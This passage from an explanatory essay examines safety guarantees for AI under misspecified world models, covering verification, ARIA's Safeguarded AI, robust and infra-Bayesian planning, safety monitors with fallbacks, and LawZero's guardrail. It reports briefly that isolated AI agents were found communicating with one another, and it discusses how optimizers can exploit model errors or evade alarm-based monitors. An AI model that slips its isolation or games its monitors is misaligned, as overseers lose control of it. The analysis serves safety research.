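|---|---|---|---|
| Software | What each instruction does | Faulty hardware, other programs, users | Realizable, for specifications about the program alone |
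| Power grid | The laws of circuits and most of the layout | Weather, wear, demand, attackers | Misspecified, but with errors that engineers can often measure |
| Human society | Very little beyond accounting rules | Reactions, new technology, new institutions | Misspecified, with errors of unknown size |

Software comes closest to the realizable case because people wrote its rules. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, and the proof covers every input, including those an attacker would choose. Omohundro adds that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify existing ones. Engineers who do this change the system until the family contains it, instead of enlarging the family, as when a factory uses a fence to keep people away from its robots.

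The guarantee covers only the designed part of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Dickson describes the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing, for which engineers used a verification tool to rule out failures from bugs in the onboard software. Their proof didn't cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of the risk.

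Side effects on other software are also hard to rule out. In the discussion of Dickson's post, one participant describes a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. To prove that this never happens, a verifier would need a model of every server the program might reach. Designers can even be wrong about environments they built themselves. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR found that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another.

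Engineers have a good physical model of a power grid and can measure its errors, but the grid also depends on how people use it. Suppose a new tariff makes electricity cheap from midnight, and a million owners set their electric cars to start charging then. At 7 kilowatts each, the cars draw 7 gigawatts within minutes. The data used to fit a model before the tariff would contain no such jump. Engineers can patch the model after the first night, or limit how many cars charge at once, which caps the jump even if they can't predict people's behaviour.

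Models of whole societies have no comparable limits on their errors. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret, and suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. The evidence suggests that a world model is misspecified if the verifier must use it to predict what people will do, and an optimizer that can influence people has many ways to bring about situations where the model is wrong.

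### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple went on to direct the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The goals in the programme's original thesis, from early 2024, were to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

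The programme changed course in November 2025. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says AI had improved faster than expected. He had planned to fund a team to develop specialized AI for the programme, but now expected general models to acquire many of the same abilities. ARIA cancelled that part and expanded its work on tools for mathematical proof from a focus on control systems to include software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He says the priorities changed because the programme needed results sooner, and information technology provides faster feedback, and because people will need good tools to oversee research done by AI. ARIA says its conviction in the original vision is unchanged.

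Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, makes cybersecurity the initial focus. It cites AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks and HACMS, an earlier American programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Proofs for large systems used to take too much human work, and Ammann expects AI to change that. The thesis also reports that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

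These reasons for choosing software do not include the claim that the true dynamics of the open world lie outside every model family. Urgency and faster feedback are enough to explain the choice, though it also fits the comparison above. Ammann still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. For epidemics and the economy, where causes are uncertain, the thesis suggests that verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct, although a consistent model can still be wrong about what people will do.

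## What can be guaranteed without assuming the exact truth is in the family?

Proving that a robot won't run into a person doesn't require a model that predicts where the person will walk. Suppose a delivery robot moves at 1 metre per second and needs one second to stop, and in its model people can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The gap between robot and person can then shrink by at most 3 metres in a second. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 3 metres, it will stop before anyone can touch it. The proof holds whether people dawdle, turn back or head straight for the robot, however likely each of these is.

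An over-approximation is a model that allows a set of possible behaviours intended to include everything the real system can do. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to over-approximate the effects of an AI system where feasible. To model people, they suggest specifying a set of behaviours and having the verifier check the safety specification against each one. An over-approximation only requires reality to stay inside the set, whereas realizability requires one member of the family to match reality exactly.

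### Why the proof carries over

Let R(s,a) be the set of states that the real system can enter after action a in state s, and let M(s,a) be the set that the model allows. The model is an over-approximation if R(s,a) lies inside M(s,a) for every state and action. The model then allows every step the real system can take, and therefore every real sequence of events. If a verifier proves that no allowed sequence ends in a collision, no real one does either.

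The model's states can be much coarser than the real ones. The robot's model might record only its distance from the nearest person, while the real state includes everyone's position, mood and clothing. The proof still holds for the real world if every real step corresponds to a step that the coarse model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues call a model with this property a sound abstraction, and the most ambitious physical models on their scale would come with a proof that they are sound abstractions.

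Suppose an optimizer scores each plan by the worst outcome in the model's set. If the real outcome is in the set, the plan can't do worse than its score, so even a stronger search can't find a plan that the model overrates. The model may still underrate good plans. The guarantee no longer holds if reality leaves the set for even one step, for example when someone sprints round a corner at 4 metres per second, faster than the set allows.

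Proving that something is possible in the model doesn't prove that it is possible in the real world. The model may allow a sequence in which everyone steps aside and the robot reaches the ward, but real people may never do that.

### Patches that widen the set

After the sprinter, the engineers patch the model by raising the speed limit for people to 4 metres per second. This adds behaviours to the set and removes none, so any plan that failed the check before the patch still fails it, and the patch can't reopen a gap that an earlier one closed. Refitting the straight-line model could reopen gaps, because each refit that lowered its prediction at one end raised it at the other.

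Widening can also end without realizability. If each patch raises the limit by at least 1 metre per second and nobody in the hospital can exceed 10, the engineers need at most eight patches after starting from 2, however strong the optimizer is. This number doesn't grow with the number of variables that describe the robot's state, because each widening patch applies everywhere. The method that divided the state space into regions could need 10²¹ patches for a helicopter.

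Raising the model's limit on how fast people can move weakens the guarantee everywhere. With a limit of 4 metres per second, the robot must brake when someone is 5 metres away. With a limit of 8, it must brake at 9 metres, even in a ward where every patient uses a walking frame. If the engineers go on until the model lets people appear anywhere at any moment, patching ends because the model can't be wrong, but the only plan that a verifier can prove safe is to stand still. Setting a different limit for each corridor would avoid some of this caution, but the engineers would again have to patch each place separately.

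Sets also grow as a model predicts further ahead. Suppose each step doubles the existing uncertainty in an object's position and then adds 1 centimetre. After ten steps, the set includes positions up to 1,023 centimetres either side of the central prediction. This is another reason to plan only a short way ahead.

### A band around the payoff curve

The payoff curve 4a(1−a) shows how much the guarantee depends on the shape of the model. The first straight line, 0.04 + 2.8a, misses each of its four data points by 0.04, so the engineers might put a band of ±0.04 around it and have the optimizer maximize the band's lower edge. At a = 1, the lower edge is 2.8 but the actual payoff is 0. The engineers keep the line and widen the band to ±2.84, just enough to include that payoff.

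The lower edge is now 2.8a − 2.8. It is still highest at a = 1, where it equals 0, so the optimizer chooses that action and gets 0. The band contains the whole true curve, so there will never be another exploit. Patching therefore ends after one patch, whereas it never ended when the engineers refitted the line, but the optimizer still chooses one of the two worst actions.

A better line doesn't help much. The narrowest band around a single straight line that covers the curve is 0.5 ± 0.5, and its lower edge is 0 everywhere. Four line segments of equal length need a band of only ±0.031, and in general n equal segments need ±1/(2n²).

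With four segments, the lower edge joins the points of the true curve at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It peaks at a = 0.5 with a value of 1, so the optimizer finds the best action and the model guarantees its full payoff. This is partly luck, because a joint falls on the peak. Five segments need a narrower band of ±0.02, but the peak then lies in the middle of a segment, and the best guarantee is 0.96. Neither family of segmented lines contains the true curve. Patching still can't end in the strict sense of leaving no ranking errors, but the loss can't exceed the full width of the band.

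Calculating these widths requires knowing the true curve, and the engineers don't know it. Measurements at the five joints can't rule out a deep dip between two of them, so to draw a trustworthy band, the engineers also need a limit on how sharply the curve can bend. If they know that its slope changes by at most 8 per unit of a, as is true here, they can put a band of ±0.0625 around straight lines between the measured points. This replaces the assumption that the truth is in the family with a weaker assumption about how far the truth can be from it, but the data still don't prove it.

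### Robust decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of decisions over many steps. Each state and action has one probability distribution over next states. In a robust Markov decision process, each has a set of distributions, P(s,a), and the planner assumes that nature always picks the worst. The value of a state is

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s,a) of [r(s,a) + γ · average of V(s′) under p],

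where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. Two papers from 2005 are the usual sources for this approach, Garud Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui's *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*.

In the hospital example, both lifts jam on 60 per cent of trips and the ramp is blocked only 40 per cent of the time, yet the Bayesian robot kept switching between the lifts and never used the ramp. A robust planner could instead consider every jam rate from 10 to 60 per cent for each lift. That range includes the real rates, whereas neither of the Bayesian robot's candidate models was true. The robust planner assumes the worst case, 60 per cent for both lifts, and takes the ramp on its first trip. It would also take the ramp if the left lift jammed on only 10 per cent of trips, and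 it would never discover this lower rate because it never tries the lift.

Someone still has to choose the sets. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes two assumptions behind most work on learning in robust decision processes. The first is that the set for each state and action is a ball, which contains every distribution within some distance of a central one. The second is that the training data come from a simulator that follows the central distributions exactly. The simulator need not match reality, but it must be close enough for reality to lie inside the balls, and the learner's family must still contain the simulator.

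### Learning which set is true

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets an agent learn with hypotheses that are each a set of probability distributions over what will happen, instead of the single distribution in an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis. Within each hypothesis, the agent judges a plan by its worst expected result across the set. The agent can still put probabilities on the hypotheses themselves, so the method combines ordinary uncertainty between hypotheses with what economists call Knightian uncertainty, or uncertainty without probabilities, inside each one.

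In Appel and Kosoy's version, each hypothesis assigns every action a set of distributions over outcomes. A hypothesis is true if, in every round, the real distribution lies in the set for the action taken. The real distribution may vary within that set from round to round, including in response to the learner's earlier actions. One of their examples is a household robot whose movements and contact with objects follow fixed probabilities, while the people around it can do anything within a set and may change their behaviour in response to the robot.

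Several hypotheses can be true at once. If the left lift jams on 20 per cent of trips, then "at most 30 per cent", "at most 50 per cent" and "anything may happen" are all true. Under each true hypothesis, there is a highest average reward that an action can guarantee. Appel and Kosoy define regret as the total amount by which the learner falls short of this guaranteed reward. A learner with low regret under every hypothesis therefore does about as well as the highest reward guaranteed under any true hypothesis.

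Including the hypothesis "anything may happen" would ensure that the family always contains a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis guarantees only the worst possible reward. How useful the guarantee is depends on how tight the tightest true hypothesis in the family is.

For problems with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, Appel and Kosoy prove that the regret is at most of order

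H · √(S³AT),

apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The best previous bound required eight times as many. Doubling the number of states also multiplies the necessary number of episodes by eight. For another special case, in which rewards depend on the action through a linear formula, they improve the dependence on the number of dimensions from its square to the number itself. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a 2024 forerunner, had already derived upper and lower bounds for choices with set-valued outcomes.

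These bounds still assume that at least one informative hypothesis is true in every round. If one mistake could permanently wreck the robot, a true hypothesis would have to allow for a wrecked robot in later rounds, so it could guarantee little. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also too slow for large problems, and they leave open whether a fast one can achieve the same dependence on T.

### How to update a set

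Updating a set of probability distributions by applying Bayes' rule to each member can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose a warehouse robot handles parcels of which exactly a third are glass. The rest are metal or wood in unknown proportions. Its soft grip works on glass and wood, and its firm grip works on metal and wood. The firm grip is certain to work on two-thirds of parcels, while the soft grip is certain to work on only one-third, so the robot plans to use the firm grip.

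Now a sensor reports that the parcel isn't wood. If every parcel that isn't glass were wood, this one would have to be glass and the firm grip would fail, so the firm grip's worst-case chance of success is zero. The soft grip's is one-third, because glass makes up at least a third of the remaining possibilities. The robot therefore switches to the soft grip. But a robot that always switches after this report is guaranteed to succeed on only a third of all parcels, half of what the original plan guaranteed.

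Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain how the infra-Bayesian rule avoids such reversals in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. For each member of the set, the agent keeps the value of the possibilities the observation ruled out and adds it to the value of those that remain. If a member puts the share of wood at w, the firm grip scores 2/3 − w for the remaining parcels plus w for the wooden ones, which is 2/3 whatever w is. The soft grip scores 1/3 + w, which is 1/3 in the worst case, so the robot keeps to its plan.

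Aryal and colleagues also built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems with no changing state. In one test, the agent chose between two arms, knowing only that the first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4, and would have done so even if the first had kept paying more. An ordinary Bayesian with a uniform prior would make the same choice, so this test illustrates the rule more than it shows an advantage.

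Another test was a bandit with a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other did so with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better arm also sometimes caused a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better but did not assign a probability to whether the world was risky.

| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
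|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most catastrophes without knowing how common risky worlds were. Its caution led to high regret when nearly all worlds were safe. Choosing the worse arm in that setting adds 0.4 to regret per pull on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. These agents' regret grew in proportion to time, unlike the regret in Appel and Kosoy's bounds.

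Both kinds of agent had the true world among their hypotheses, so this experiment is evidence only that worst-case planning resists a bad prior. It doesn't show how such an agent would fare with a family that lacks the truth, for example if neither model had described the trap.

### Does the warning come before the harm?

A system can also watch for signs that reality no longer fits any model in the set, and hand control to a safer fallback if it finds them. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of an autonomous vehicle, monitors check the world model's assumptions during driving. If an assumption fails, or seems about to, a backup system takes over. The backup has a more modest specification and a model with weaker assumptions, so the same failure is less likely to disable it too. Ammann also includes monitoring in the programme's plans, as an extra defence alongside proofs. Her thesis aims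 for models that can express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty.

Suppose the delivery robot's main model limits people to 2 metres per second, and its backup model allows 8. A monitor takes 0.3 seconds to detect that someone is moving too fast, and the robot then takes a second to stop. In those 1.3 seconds, the gap between the robot and the person can shrink by up to 11.7 metres. The handover to the backup model is safe if the robot can see at least that far. If a runner comes out of a doorway 5 metres away, the alarm is correct but sounds too late for the robot to stop in time. To prove that the fallback works, a verifier has to check that the robot can stop in time from every state it might be in when the alarm sounds.

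The fallback may also depend on the assumption that has just failed. On a wet floor, the robot discovers that its brakes are weak only when it brakes, which is too late if a person is already in front of it. Testing the brakes in an empty corridor first would give an earlier warning.

Warnings take longer when the model predicts probabilities. The robot that slipped twice as often as its model predicted would need about 335 steps to gather strong evidence of the error, and would slip about 33 times in those steps. This warning is early enough to be useful if each slip is only a nuisance, but if one slip can injure a patient, the injury may happen before the warning.

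Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, try to get the warning before the robot acts. Their toy example is a car whose world model was trained without recordings of cars entering a danger zone. When the model simulated the car driving in, the simulated car teleported to a safe place, much like the G1's box. A safety filter that relied on this model would let the car drive in.

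UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next state and measures how much they disagree, after separating out ordinary randomness. It treats strong disagreement as a failure. It then finds the states in the world model from which the robot can still avoid both known failures and uncertain predictions, and learns a fallback policy that does so. Before each action, it predicts the next state and switches to the fallback policy if that state leaves too little margin for avoiding failure.

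They tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The results cover 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time | Succeeded | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% | 37.7% |
| Variant that doesn't separate out randomness | 18% | 28% | 54% | 50.9% |

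UNISafe halved the failure rate and raised the success rate, so its warnings often came in time, but one attempt in five still failed. The variant had slightly fewer failures, mostly in exchange for more unfinished tasks. Seo and colleagues also used UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga. When they replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower, fewer ended in collapse with UNISafe than with the filter that accounted only for recorded failures.

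How well the filter works depends heavily on the threshold at which disagreement triggers an alarm. Seo and colleagues set this threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out recordings to limit how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations. In a test with the toy car, the resulting filter detected 95 per cent of unsafe states, compared with 43 per cent when the threshold was 0.3 higher. The statistical guarantee doesn't limit missed dangers, because that would require examples of the unfamiliar situations. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs, and they warn that the model can be wrong even in familiar situations.

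That last problem is especially serious for a misspecified family. Suppose five networks could represent only straight lines, and each learned the payoff curve from thousands of points spread evenly between 0 and 1. All five would predict about 2/3 everywhere, so they would agree almost perfectly, even though the true payoff at both ends is 0. Disagreement reveals estimation error but can miss modelling error, because members of the same family tend to converge on the same approximation. An optimizer that must avoid alarms could still choose a plan for which all the networks make the same error.

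Checking predictions against observations can reveal modelling error, but only after something unexpected has happened. This is often soon enough to correct a robot that drifts off course. Checking is less useful for a plan whose first visible sign of trouble is the harm itself, such as prescribing a drug whose harmful effects appear years later.

### What LawZero assumes instead

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different approach to safety without an exact model. A predictor is trained to estimate the probability of statements about the world, and its target is the Bayesian posterior given a fixed body of data. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm by too much, and withholding can trigger a fallback.

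The design still assumes realizability, because its case for accuracy requires at least one correct causal model in the family. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that the family includes models written in natural language, mathematics or computer code of any length. Their argument resembles the case for the family of all programs.

Their main safety theorem doesn't need that requirement, because it measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm and not by what would really happen. A predictor counts as dangerous if, according to the posterior, using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of harm above a set limit. At every stage of training, the theorem gives

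probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R.

The possible predictors at the start of training are grouped by how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share.

The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, so its value depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each, which requires the predictor to misjudge all 10,000 exchanges as safe. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1 per cent, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, since real mistakes may share a cause. They expect C to be small because training never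 rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, and so does not directly favour dangerous ones. No one can yet calculate either number directly.

A third assumption is that the posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail. Checking answers one at a time doesn't establish this. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and these increases added up, the odds would rise about 148-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1.5 in 100. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate check on the whole sequence of answers.

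They also leave open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant dangers. If every model in the family omitted wet floors, the posterior would underestimate the risk of collisions, and a predictor that copied it perfectly would still count as safe. The 2024 guardrail did bound the true risk, but only by assuming that the true theory was in the family and had some prior weight.

The theorem is about a predictor that might acquire goals of its own during training, which is a different problem from exploit patching. An optimizer can find exploits even if the predictor's errors are uncoordinated, because it can query the predictor on thousands of plans and select the ones the predictor happens to get wrong. Bengio and colleagues say their result doesn't cover adversarial questions or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.
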